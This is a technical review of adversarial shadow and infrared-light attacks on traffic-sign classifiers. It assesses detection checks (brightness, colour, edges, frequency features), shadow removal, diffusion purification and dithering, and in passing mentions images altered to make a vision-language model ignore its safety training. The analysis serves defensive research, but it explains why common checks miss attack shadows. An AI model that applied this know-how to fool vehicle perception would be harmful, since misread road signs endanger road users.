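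Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, tested shadows whose position did not depend on the classifier. They applied 12 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity to images of real Belgian traffic signs, then tested seven simple classifiers, including a shallow convolutional network, on 3,334 images for each kind and level. The shadows were dark vertical lines across the whole scene, and accuracy fell only slightly as the lines got darker. At their most severe, blur and overexposure each lowered accuracy by at least 27%, and errors in video encoding lowered it by at least 46%.

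Those shadows were not very realistic. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), which describes the videos behind the images, says the lines came from a "Venetian Blinds" filter in editing software. The researchers set the five levels by eye, from one with no visible effect on the signs to one that made small and distant signs nearly impossible to make out. The levels have no k value to compare with the attacks, and the evenly spaced bars look more like the shadow of a fence than that of a tree. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows the synthetic bars next to photographs of naturally shaded signs from LISA and GTSDB, a German sign-detection dataset.

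Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) come closer to the shadow of an actual tree in *Synset Signset Germany*. They rendered 105,500 images of 211 types of German sign, with a randomly placed tree in three quarters of the scenes. Whether its shadow fell on the sign depended on the Sun's position, which was also random. A network trained on GTSRB classified 99.9% of GTSRB's own test signs correctly, but only 89.4% and 87.4% of the rendered signs, depending on the rendering software. That drop can't be attributed to shadows alone, because the renderings also varied in dirt, blur, noise and exposure. A network trained on the renderings classified 99.5% of them correctly.

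These results at least put a ceiling on the harm from ordinary shadows. The errors on shaded signs cannot outnumber all errors, so

share of shaded signs misread ≤ overall error rate / share of signs that are shaded

Neither image set comes with a published count of shaded signs, so the table gives the ceiling for three assumed shares.

| Training images → test images | Overall error rate | Ceiling if 5% are shaded | Ceiling if 20% are shaded | Ceiling if 50% are shaded |
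| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTSRB → GTSRB | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Renderings → renderings | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| GTSRB → renderings | 10.6% | none | 53% | 21% |

A modern classifier seems to misread at most a few percent of shaded signs, and perhaps far fewer, when the images resemble its training data. For unfamiliar images, the upper bound is too high to be useful. These figures are also averages over many signs, whereas π describes one sign and one classifier. An average of 1% could mean that π is 1% for every sign, or that one sign in a hundred stands under a tree whose shadow almost always causes a misreading.

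Sielemann and colleagues could settle part of this by rendering each scene with and without the tree's shadow, which would show directly how often the shadow turns a right answer into a wrong one. They already record the random settings behind each image, and they have used their software to vary motion blur alone, which lowered a classifier's robustness score from 0.90 to 0.84.

Other work on natural conditions provides only indirect evidence about π. Zhang and colleagues measured performance losses in lane detectors on deliberately difficult scenes, so their results do not show how much harm a typical shadow does. Vassilev and colleagues tested five object detectors on stop signs, mainly in simulation, and found that fog and a low Sun reduced performance most. Performance was also worse when the sign was partly hidden or farther away. A low Sun both dims the scene and lengthens shadows,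 and the study does not separate the two effects.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) extends beyond driving. Its program uses an image editor to change the background, weather or surface material, and keeps the changes that bring a general-purpose image classifier closer to an error. It can query the classifier up to 100 times per image. Because the program selects changes for their effect, its success rate does not show how often such conditions cause errors by chance. But a description of a change that worked on one image often worked on others of the same class, and sometimes on other classifiers. A weakness that general can cause errors without an attacker. If shadows behave in the same way, π may be close to zero for most signs and high for a few.

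### What the attacks share

All of these shadow attacks adjust very few numbers. A triangle has six coordinates, a four-cornered polygon has eight, and a bright stripe on the road needs four values. A colour frame in the study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues contains 49,152 pixel values. An attack that sets each pixel value separately can leave a texture that no natural process would produce, but a search over six coordinates has little freedom to do so.

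The attacks also use ordinary light levels. Zhong and colleagues centre their tests on the average darkness of shadows in real photographs, and the lane study matches the brightness of its stripes to the average difference between sunlit and shaded areas.

An adversarial shadow differs from most ordinary ones in its position, which the attacker's search chooses using the classifier's output. Digital versions also have other peculiarities. Zhong and colleagues draw sharp-edged triangles with a single darkness value, k, throughout, while MohajerAnsari and colleagues blur the boundary. A check that distinguishes these images from photographs of real shadows may only be detecting how the researchers drew them. When an attacker shades a real sign, sunlight makes the shadow's edge soft and its darkness uneven, and the search determines only its outline and position.

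## Running brightness, colour, edge and frequency checks

A pixel-level check on a shaded sign usually finds the shadow, measures a cue such as darkness or edge sharpness, and compares the measurement with a threshold. Some checks skip the first step and measure the whole image. A check can fail because it marks the wrong pixels as shadow, because the cue is the same for adversarial and ordinary shadows, or because a threshold that suits one set of images doesn't suit another.

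### Finding the shadow

The simplest method marks dark pixels. *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (2025) describes image-correction software that uses two measures of brightness: V, the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and Y, a weighted average of the three. The software marks a pixel as shadow if its V is no higher than the mean V of the image and its Y is at most 165.

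This rule would find shadows that aren't there on a traffic sign. Suppose a speed-limit sign in full sun is 50% white (V = 230), 30% red (V = 190) and 20% black (V = 30). The mean V is 178, so the rule marks the black numerals as shadow. This error may matter little to software that only brightens dark parts of a road scene, but it would mislead a check for attacks.

Neural networks do much better than such rules. Researchers score shadow detectors by *balanced error rate*, the average of the percentage of shadow pixels missed and the percentage of lit pixels wrongly marked as shadow. On the SBU test photographs, a 2011 method with hand-designed features had a balanced error rate of 25.0%, and by 2020 the best network reached 3.15%.

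*Mitigating Intensity Bias in Shadow Detection via Feature Decomposition and Reweighting* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) showed that shadow-detection networks still relied heavily on brightness. Leading detectors mistook a dark traffic cone in the light for a shadow and missed yellow lane markings inside a shadow. Brightening the photographs by 20% changed the masks considerably, although the shadows had not moved. The obvious remedy, training on brightened and darkened copies, raised the error rate.

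Zhu and colleagues instead split the network's features into two groups. They trained one group to stay the same when the brightness of the whole image shifts, and the other to predict the size of the shift. The detector then combines the groups, with a weight μ on the brightness-dependent one. When the researchers let the network learn μ, it rose towards 1, so the network went back to relying on brightness. The best results came at μ = 0.4, so brightness was still a useful cue. The split lowered the error rate on SBU from 3.32% to 3.04%. The detector could still fail at night, because its training images were all taken by day.

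Later detectors have reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Adaptive Illumination Mapping for Shadow Detection in Raw Images* (2023), Sun, Xu and colleagues found that several detectors, including the one from 2021, mistook an object's black border for shadow. They blame the camera's processing, which compresses a wide range of light into an ordinary image file and can erase the small difference between black paint in the light and a paler surface in the shade. They therefore collected 7,019 raw images, which store the sensor's values before this processing, and built a detector for them.

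The new detector had an error rate of 2.61% on Sun and colleagues' test images, compared with 7.55% for the 2021 detector, which also did worse than several older detectors. Raw data explain only part of the gain, since the new detector's error rate was 2.97% on ordinary images and two of the older detectors got worse when Sun and colleagues trained them on raw images.

In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues were still working on objects darker than the shadows beside them, in *SwinShadow*. *Test-Time Intensity Consistency Adaptation for Shadow Detection* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addressed detectors' tendency to mark dark areas as shadow. The method briefly retrains the detector on the test images so that its masks for two differently cropped, resized and flipped copies of an image agree. This cut one network's error rate on SBU from 6.07% to 4.72%, but required five rounds of training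 before each result. Too many rounds made the masks worse again.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shadow Detection from a Vision-Language Perspective* that a single colour image may sometimes lack enough evidence to tell a shadow from a dark surface, and they use language as an additional guide.

The 3% error rate is an average over general photographs, and the errors are concentrated on dark surfaces in the light and bright surfaces in the shade. A traffic sign with black numerals on a white background has plenty of both. Cropping tightly to the sign also removes the surrounding scene, which these networks use as context. The masks may therefore be less accurate on signs than on the benchmark photographs, although this is an inference.

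A wrong mask also distorts the estimate of k. Suppose a check estimates k by dividing the mean lightness inside the mask by the mean lightness outside it. On the unshaded speed-limit sign, the mask contains only black numerals with a lightness of 20, and the rest of the sign has a mean lightness of 70. The result is k = 0.29, which would indicate a very dark shadow even though the sign has none. Comparing shaded white with lit white would avoid this error, but the software would have to identify which pixels show the same paint, and some of that paint would have to be in the light.

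Even a perfect mask shows only where the shadow is, not whether a piece of cardboard or a branch cast it.

### Darkness

Suppose the mask is perfect, the estimate of k is accurate, and the check flags every shadow with k below 0.5. It would flag the average ordinary shadow, which has a k of 0.43. It would also miss adversarial shadows with k = 0.60, which misled the tested classifiers on 89% of LISA signs and 80% of GTSRB signs.

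A different threshold would not solve this, because adversarial shadows should be about as dark as ordinary ones in the same light. Successful attacks are only slightly darker on average, because dark shadows fool the classifier slightly more often.

We can estimate the size of that difference by assuming that k for ordinary shadows follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and that attackers face the same conditions. The mean comes from the SBU photographs, but the standard deviation is a guess. Weighting each k by the attack's published success rate gives the following shares.

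| Flag every shadow with k below | Ordinary shadows flagged | Successful LISA attacks flagged | Successful GTSRB attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| 0.60 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

At each of these thresholds, the check flags attacks and ordinary shadows at almost the same rate. Flagging a random 76% of shaded signs would work nearly as well. A different spread of k would change the percentages, but the two rates would still be close because the success rate varies little over the common range of darkness.

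A darkness check might still catch imitations of shadows. Black tape with a lightness of 20 on a white ground with a lightness of 90 gives k = 0.22. A real shadow that left 15% of the light on the same ground would give about 0.45. An engineer who knew how dark real shadows get on a given sign could flag anything darker. The shadow of a piece of cardboard in sunlight would pass this test, because light from the sky reaches it just as it reaches the shadow of a tree trunk. Nobody appears to have tried such a limit on traffic signs.

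### Colour and saturation

A colour check compares the a and b values of the shaded paint with those of the same paint in the light. A drop in lightness with little change in colour suggests a shadow, while a large change in colour suggests a sticker, fresh paint or a coloured lamp.

The attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* should leave a trace in the image's colour. An infrared lamp shines through a transparent film with a printed pattern and projects the pattern onto a sign. People can't see the infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mostly in its red channel.

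Cardboard and a branch should cast shadows of much the same colour, because the same sky lights the shaded area. This skylight often makes outdoor shadows slightly blue. The shadows that Zhong and colleagues simulated lack this tint, since their program leaves a and b unchanged. A colour check trained on simulated attacks and real ordinary shadows could therefore score well by detecting the missing blue, then fail on shadows cast by real cardboard. This follows from how shadows form, but no published experiment appears to have tested it.

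Colour checks work much better against attacks that add light. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a small rotating bar of infrared lights and mounted it on or in front of traffic signs. The bar spins fast enough for a camera to record a bright disc or a pattern of sectors, while a person sees only a nearly transparent fan. In many of their tests, classifiers misread the sign in every frame.

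Their detector looks for *saturated* pixels, those at or near the highest value a camera can record. It works in four steps:

1. Find connected groups of pixels in which red, green and blue are all close to 255.
2. Draw a larger box around each group.
3. Count, for each colour, how many pixels in the box have one of the five highest values found there.
4. Flag the image if the counts for red and blue are both higher than the count for green.

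The last step works because the camera in these tests recorded infrared light as magenta, a mixture of red and blue. The researchers ran the detector on more than 180,000 images. It caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the sign, the size of the display and the light. It raised two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images.

That is about 74 false alarms per million images, which is very low. The rate probably makes the detector look better than it is, because the 27,000 images are frames from videos of two signs in a few places and represent far fewer independent scenes. The rule also depends on the camera. Other sensors show infrared light as red or purple, and Kühr and colleagues note that an engineer would have to adapt the rule to each one. Still, the detector shows that a simple pixel-level check can work when an attack adds light with a colour balance that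 ordinary scenes rarely contain.

Shading a sign removes light, so it doesn't create the saturated region with a magenta fringe that this detector checks for. The detector should therefore pass both adversarial and incidental shadows.

When Kühr and colleagues fitted an infrared filter to the camera, the display vanished from the image and the classifiers read every sign correctly. No optical filter could remove a shadow, because a shadow is an absence of the visible light that the camera needs to read the sign.

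### Edges and shapes

The projected infrared pattern consists of up to 192 small squares. The shape-counting check in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* finds them with Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines the separate regions in an image.

| | Static scenes | Moving vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold (number of regions) | 22 | 9 |
| Clean images | 54 | 476 |
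| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Attacks missed | 2.05% | 25.3% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 0% | about 3.4% |

These are good results for such a simple rule, and much better than those of the other defences in the study. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against image blurring or a classifier retrained on attacked images. But the clean static set has only 54 images. A check that wrongly flags 5% of clean images in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them.

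The need for two thresholds is more worrying. From a moving car, the sign is often small and distant, so the model finds fewer regions and the threshold has to drop from 22 to 9. A check in a real car would need to adjust its threshold for distance.

A single triangular shadow adds few regions to the count. A German "speed limit 30" sign has about five regions: the red ring, the white field, the two numerals and the white inside the zero. If the shadow's edge splits only the white field and one numeral in two, the count rises to seven. If it splits all five regions in two, the count rises to ten, which is far below the static threshold of 22 and just above the threshold of 9 for a moving car.

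The real counts could differ, because Segment Anything might also outline the whole sign or miss a soft shadow edge. Nobody appears to have run this check on shadows. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the triangle would also flag many signs under trees.

The sharpness of the shadow's edge is another possible cue, since nearby cardboard casts a crisper shadow than a distant branch. A small image hides much of this difference. If a sign 60 cm across fills a crop 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 1.9 cm. The penumbra widens by about 1 cm per metre of distance, so the shadow's edge is about half a pixel wide for cardboard one metre away, two or three pixels for cardboard at five metres, and five pixels for a branch at ten metres.

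A high-resolution camera would measure the edge better, but the result would still be ambiguous. A sharp edge shows only that the object casting the shadow is close to the sign, and that object could as easily be a lamp post or a neighbouring sign as a piece of cardboard. An attacker could also soften the edge by using a larger piece of cardboard further away. Edge sharpness is therefore most useful where an engineer already knows that nothing stands near the sign.

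Edge maps can also serve as an extra input to the classifier, but that changes how it reads the sign and doesn't detect attacks.

### Frequencies and gradients

The small pixel changes in many digital attacks can leave a fine texture that statistics pick up. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe a check that reduces each image to 51 numbers and gives them to a small classifier, which decides whether the image is adversarial:

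- Nine numbers describe how the image's energy is spread over low, middle and high frequencies.
- Thirty-nine describe gradients, meaning how steeply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which direction.
- Two describe the density of edges and the strength of texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

The check doesn't need access to the model under attack, and it has only 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, so it could run on a small device.

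Yang and colleagues tested it on three standard attacks that use the classifier's gradients to choose small pixel changes, and on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test images came from the same kind of attack, and between about 86% and 99.6% when they came from different kinds.

The lowest of these scores arose because the cut-off set using one attack was in the wrong place for the other. The check still ranked nearly all attacked images above the clean ones, with an area under the ROC curve above 99%.

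FeatureLens also detected altered images meant to make a vision-language model ignore its safety training. It was more accurate when larger changes were allowed, rising from 86.8% when each pixel could change by up to 16 levels out of 255 to 98.2% when there was no limit. A shadow changes pixels by far more than 16 levels, but that doesn't necessarily make it easy for FeatureLens to detect.

Shadows are difficult for frequency checks because they spread their energy over the frequencies differently from noise. The table compares two changes to a row of 32 pixels. The first darkens half the row by 120 levels, about what a shadow at k = 0.43 does to a pale surface. The second is noise that raises or lowers every pixel by 8 levels at random. For each change, the table gives the energy (the mean squared deviation from the row's average) and the share of it in the finer half of the frequencies,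 from 9 to 16 cycles per row. The calculation treats the row as repeating, as the Fourier transform does.

| Change to the row | Total energy | Energy in the finer half | Share in the finer half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow with a sharp edge | 3,600 | 142 | 4% |
| Shadow with an edge five pixels wide | 2,880 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Random noise of 8 levels | 62 | 30 | 48% |

Nearly half of the noise's energy is in fine detail, compared with very little of the shadows' energy. A sharp-edged shadow still has more fine detail than the noise in absolute terms, because a large step in brightness contains high frequencies. But the border of a sign and the outline of its numerals are also large steps, so they contain high frequencies too. If the shadow has a soft edge, like one cast by a distant branch, most of its fine detail disappears.

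Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that their features separate attacked from clean images. It starts with an inequality:

(distance between the feature values of the clean and attacked image)² ≥ (change in high-frequency energy)² + (change in gradient entropy)²

Gradient entropy measures how varied the gradients are. The inequality holds for any two images, adversarial or not, because both quantities are among the features that make up the distance. The second step is that a linear classifier can separate the two images if the distance between them is larger than the normal variation among images of the same kind. The proof builds a separating boundary for one clean image and its attacked copy. It doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images, so the support for FeatureLens comes from its test results.

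Shadows are unlikely to meet the condition in the second step. Normal images of traffic signs include signs shaded by trees, poles and buildings, so an adversarial shadow can move a sign's features far from their unshaded values and still leave them within the range of ordinary shaded signs.

FeatureLens might still score well in a careless test. If an engineer trained it on signs with adversarial shadows and clean signs with no shadow, the 51 numbers would probably separate the two groups well, because a large dark region changes the balance of frequencies and adds strong edges. The resulting detector would respond to shadows in general, so it would flag the shade of a tree as readily as an attack. This is also a prediction, since Yang and colleagues report no results for shadows.

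If the training set included ordinary shadows of similar size and darkness, FeatureLens would have much less information for telling adversarial shadows from ordinary ones. Its features measure the strength of frequencies, gradients and edges over the whole image, but record little about where they occur. Moving a triangular shadow a few centimetres across a sign can determine whether the classifier reads the sign correctly. The same move would change the 51 feature values only slightly, and most of that change would come from the shadow covering different paint.

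## Removing the shadow or cleaning the image before classification

Correcting the image avoids having to decide whether a shadow was cast deliberately. Software that restored a shaded sign to its fully lit appearance would treat shadows from a branch and from cardboard alike, so it could prevent ordinary misreadings as well as attacks. The engineer would not have to change the classifier. But the software has to estimate what the camera recorded poorly, and a wrong estimate can damage the symbol that the classifier has to recognize.

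### How shadow removal works

A shadow multiplies the light from each point by a factor A, so removing it means estimating A and dividing by it. Consider a sign with white paint that reflects 80% of the light and black numerals that reflect 4%. A shadow covers half of it and leaves 14% of the light, which is what k = 0.43 means on a pale surface. The software works in four steps:

1. **Estimate the mask.** Mark the pixels that appear to lie in shadow.
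2. **Estimate the lost light.** Compare shaded white paint, which sends the camera 0.112 units of light, with lit white paint, which sends 0.80. The ratio is 0.14.
3. **Rescale.** Divide the shaded values by 0.14. The white returns to 0.80, and the numerals rise from 0.0056 to 0.04.
4. **Repair the boundary.** A rises gradually from 0.14 to 1 across the penumbra, so each pixel there needs its own factor.

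Older methods carry out these steps with hand-written rules. Guo and colleagues describe some that delete the jump in brightness at the shadow's edge and rebuild the image from the remaining gradients. Neural networks learn the correction, mostly from pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without the shadow. One network estimates a scale factor and a constant to add, and another blends the photograph with over-exposed versions of itself. Many produce the lit image directly, using the unshaded parts as a guide to colour and brightness.

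### How removal can damage a sign

Rescaling amplifies noise along with the paint. If the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 on the scale above, dividing by 0.14 raises it to 0.036. How much noisier the restored region looks than the lit one depends on the source of the noise. Noise from the camera's electronics is about equally strong in light and shade, so it ends up about seven times as strong in the restored region. Noise from the random arrival of light grows with the square root of the light, so it starts out weaker in the shadow and ends up about 2.7 times as strong as in the lit region.

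Rescaling amplifies the numerals and the noise by the same factor, so the numerals stand out from the noise as well as they did before. But the corrected sign now has a clean part and a grainy part, and the border between them still has the shape of the shadow. Smoothing would hide the grain but also remove fine detail. The *NTIRE 2023 Image Shadow Removal Challenge Report* (2023) noted that restored regions tended to look blurry.

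Errors at the edge of the mask leave a more obvious trace. Halfway across the penumbra, the paint receives 57% of full light. If the mask ends there and the software brightens everything inside it by a single factor, white paint just inside the mask becomes four times too bright and turns pure white, while white paint just outside stays at 57% of its proper brightness. A bright line and a dark line then run side by side across the sign. In *Retinex-guided Histogram Transformer for Mask-free Shadow Removal* (2025), an older removal network left visible remnants of this kind along shadow boundaries. *ShadowHack* (2024) adds a small network that corrects the mask before the main network uses it.

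Shadow removal can fade the black numerals on a sign that has no shadow, because detectors can mistake dark paint for shade. If the software divides the brightness of a fully lit numeral by 0.14, it rises from 0.04 to 0.29, a medium grey. The white around the numeral was 20 times as bright and is now less than three times as bright.

Small signs are also hard to restore because the stroke of a numeral may be only one or two pixels across in a crop 32 pixels wide. A network that cannot recover the stroke from the shaded pixels may fill the gap with whatever fits its training photographs. A 3 differs from an 8 only on its left side, so a plausible repair could turn "speed limit 30" into "speed limit 80". Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens on signs.

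Networks that generate images seem particularly prone to changing the scene when they remove a shadow. According to *Winner of CVPR2026 NTIRE Challenge on Image Shadow Removal* (2026), the entries ranked second and fourth in that contest removed the shadow with large diffusion models, then used a second stage mainly to bring the result closer to the original.

### What image-quality scores measure

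The NTIRE contests are the main public comparison of shadow removers. Vasluianu, Seizinger and colleagues (2025), in *NTIRE 2025 Image Shadow Removal Challenge Report*, gave teams 1,000 pairs of photographs for training and tested 17 entries on 75 new images. The photographs showed objects of many shapes and materials under artificial studio lights.

Three of the scores compare the restored image with a photograph of the same scene without the shadow. PSNR expresses the average error per pixel in decibels, and a higher value means less error. SSIM measures how well local brightness, contrast and structure agree, with 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures how much the images differ in a neural network's features, and lower is better. Imaging experts also graded ten of the restored images on a scale where the untreated photograph scores 3 and the best possible result scores 10.

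| Team | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Experts' grade | Runtime (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-Shadow | 25.34 | 0.839 | 0.078 | 8.75 | 1.0 |
| LUMOS | 25.38 | 0.838 | 0.095 | 8.20 | 1.2 |
| ACVLab | 25.90 | 0.842 | 0.124 | 8.10 | 1.63 |

X-Shadow won both the fidelity and visual-quality rankings, although ACVLab had better PSNR and SSIM. The experts graded two of the 17 entries below the untreated photograph. One team, MIDAS, found that the removal stage it had adopted also changed the brightness and colours of objects, so it added a colour-correction stage. The 2026 winner reached 26.57 dB on a different test set, so the two years' scores don't show how much the methods improved.

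None of these scores shows whether a classifier would still read a sign correctly. PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A score of 25.34 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels out of 255. An error of that size spread evenly over a sign would leave the number legible. But a remover could restore a 32-by-32-pixel sign flawlessly except for ten pixels, which it darkens by 150 levels, turning a 3 into an 8. The PSNR of the sign would be 24.7 dB, almost the same as the winner's score. If the sign filled 1% of a larger photograph and the rest were perfect, the photograph would score 44.7 dB, far better than any entry in the contest.

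SSIM also averages over the image, so it can hide a small but decisive change. LPIPS is closer to a test of recognition because it uses a network trained to classify objects, but the features of a general-purpose network may not change much when a single digit changes.

The contest's photographs also differ from photographs of traffic signs. Vasluianu and colleagues criticise older image sets for showing only hard shadows cast by sunlight on flat surfaces, with the occluder outside the picture. That is a limitation for most uses, but a shaded sign fits the description fairly well. An engineer training a shadow remover for signs might therefore get more from the older sets, or from new photographs of signs taken in the same way.

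### What happens to recognition after removal

An engineer would want to know the classifier's accuracy after correction on clean signs, signs in ordinary shade and attacked signs. No published study appears to have run a shadow remover on attacked traffic signs. The nearest measurement is in a master's thesis on street scenes, *Generative Adversarial Networks for Shadow Removal to Improve Semantic Segmentation* (Bruggink, 2023), which tests whether removing shadows helps a network that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on.

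Bruggink tested two shadow-removal networks. On photographs from shadow-removal datasets, the better network brought 99.8% of images closer to their unshaded versions, as measured by SSIM. When the same network was applied to street scenes from CamVid, a set of labelled driving videos, the share of correctly labelled pixels rose in only 15% or 12% of the scenes, depending on which dataset supplied the training images. The other network improved 74.5% of the shadow-removal photographs, but raised labelling accuracy in only 10% or 8% of the street scenes.

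Both networks brightened large dark areas, especially the road. The more they brightened a scene, the worse the labelling became, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.82. The weaker network also changed areas outside the shadow, making them less like the unshaded photograph in more than 90% of the images.

After retraining on street scenes with artificial shadows, the better remover improved the labelling in up to 91% of the images. But the test shadows were generated in the same way as the training shadows, so real shadows could be harder to remove. The version trained on shadows of intermediate darkness improved the SSIM of 94% of the test images, compared with 83% for the version trained on the darkest shadows.

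A shadow remover can evidently help recognition when its training images resemble the scenes it will be used on. For traffic signs, those images would have to include many black numerals in full light, so that the network learns to leave them unchanged.

### Attacks on the remover

Adding a shadow-removal network gives attackers another target. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-Adaptive Attacks* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds faint noise to a shaded photograph to make the network's output differ as much as possible from normal. The attack limits each pixel's change to a fixed percentage of its value, because noise is easier to see in dark areas. At the strongest setting the limit is about 6%, so a pixel with a value of 200 can change by about 12 levels and a shaded pixel with a value of 80 by about 5.

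The table shows the effect on ShadowFormer, one of the five networks tested, for two versions of the same image set, ISTD and ISTD+. ISTD+ corrects lighting differences between the shaded and unshaded photographs in ISTD.

| Largest change to a pixel | ISTD, PSNR | ISTD, SSIM | ISTD+, PSNR | ISTD+, SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 30.58 dB | 0.957 | 32.73 dB | 0.962 |
| About 3% of its value | 19.68 dB | 0.917 | 27.28 dB | 0.940 |
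| About 6% of its value | 16.62 dB | 0.851 | 23.65 dB | 0.879 |

On ISTD, the typical error rises from about 8 brightness levels to about 38. These results are from 2024, and no later study appears to have repeated the attack on newer shadow removers. The 2025 contest did not include attacks.

Someone with a piece of cardboard cannot add such noise to the camera's image, so a more realistic attacker would look for a shadow that the remover handles badly. The search by Zhong and colleagues uses only the classifier's scores, so it would run unchanged with a remover placed in front of the classifier. It might find a shadow that the remover misses, or one whose leftover edge crosses a numeral where it causes a misclassification. Running this search would be a good test of the defence, because it would find nothing if the remover worked well on every shadow.

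### Diffusion purification

Purification doesn't try to find the shadow. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise gradually. To purify an image, the software first adds noise to it:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × random noise

Here α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier classifies the result. The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's small changes, so that the model rebuilds an ordinary image from the content that survives. The model needs no examples of attacks.

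Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their attacks altered pixel values, the strength or alignment of the image's frequencies, or several of these together. The table gives the average accuracy of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
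| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.01% | 77.3% |

Purification undid most of the damage but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Amerehi and Healy point out that studies often leave out this loss, although nobody running a real system can know in advance which images are clean. For ResNet-50, less noise preserved slightly more accuracy on clean images but gave less protection.

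The attacks on ViT-B and Swin-B lay mainly in the middle and low frequencies, so purification can undo smooth changes as well as fine texture. But those changes were small, and a rough calculation shows why the method would probably leave a larger change like a shadow in place.

In an ordinary image file, the lit white paint of the example sign has a value of about 231, the shaded white paint 94 and a shaded numeral 17. On the schedule that diffusion models commonly use, the noise level chosen by Amerehi and Healy amounts to about 66 brightness levels per pixel. Averaging over pixels divides the noise by the square root of their number. For a 500-pixel shadow, the noise in the average is 3 levels, compared with a drop in brightness of 137. For a ten-pixel stroke of a numeral, it is 21 levels, compared with a contrast of 77. As the noise increases, it would therefore hide the numeral long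 before it hid the shadow.

The reconstruction is unlikely to remove the shadow either, because the model learned from ordinary photographs, many of which contain shadows. Purification might still help if a misreading depends on a delicate detail, such as the exact position of the shadow's edge. Amerehi and Healy did not test shadows or traffic signs.

### Quantisation and dithering

*Quantisation* rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, which removes small changes. With only two levels, 0 and 255, the example sign's shaded white paint (94) and shaded numeral (17) would both become 0, and the number would disappear into a solid black patch in the shape of the shadow. With three levels, the white would round to the middle level and the numeral to 0, so the number would remain visible.

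*Dithering* also rounds each pixel, but adds the rounding error to unprocessed neighbouring pixels. With two levels, shaded white paint becomes a mix of black and white dots, with about 37% white to preserve the average brightness. On a small sign, however, the dots are about as large as the strokes of a numeral.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 2 to 20 levels per colour channel with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on photographs of everyday objects. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 3 levels out of 255. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean images and under the strongest of the three attacks.

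| Correction | Clean | Attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.9% | 0.4% |
| Dithering, 2 levels | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Dithering, 8 levels | 93.7% | 6.4% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| Blur alone | 90.8% | 69.7% |
| Diffusion with strong noise | 80.6% | 79.4% |

Two levels destroyed so much content that the model misclassified clean photographs of other things as potted plants or bottles. Twenty levels preserved both the content and the attack. Three levels followed by a blur protected about as well as diffusion and did much less harm to clean images.

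Belousov and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who took the dithering into account when choosing the perturbation. Accuracy with three levels and blur fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%. This is stronger evidence than most such defences have, though it applies only to changes of up to 3 levels.

Dithering and blurring are unlikely to work as well against shadows. A shadow changes the average brightness of each small area it covers, and dithering preserves that average. Blurring does too, except near edges. The blur in the study also spans nine pixels, more than a quarter of the width of a 32-pixel sign, so it would smear the numerals unless the engineer used a smaller blur or enlarged the image first.

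### When correction is worth its cost

If the software corrects every sign, it has to prevent more errors than it causes. Let s be the share of signs in shade, π the average share of those that the classifier misreads because of the shadow, and π′ the share that it still misreads after correction. Let c be the share of unshaded signs that correction spoils. Correction reduces the total number of errors if

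s × (π − π′) > (1 − s) × c

With 20% of signs in shade and π = 1%, even a perfect shadow remover reduces total errors only if it causes fewer than one new error per 400 unshaded signs. In the tests above, diffusion purification and three-level dithering lowered accuracy on clean photographs by at least 3 percentage points. The loss could be smaller on signs, which are simpler than everyday scenes, but it would have to be much smaller for correction to help. A larger loss could be worth accepting where attacks are common or π is high, as on a road lined with trees.

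The software could instead correct only the signs on which it finds a shadow. That leaves most unshaded signs unchanged, but it still alters those whose dark numerals look like shade.

A vehicle could also read both the original and the corrected image, and look for other evidence when the answers differ. To go unnoticed, an attacker would need a shadow that produces the same wrong answer in both, which is harder because the shadow attack gives little control over which wrong answer appears. If correction damaged the image of a clean sign enough to change the answer, the result would be a false alarm instead of a misreading. If this happened on 5% of clean signs, there would be about 50,000 false alarms per million clean signs.

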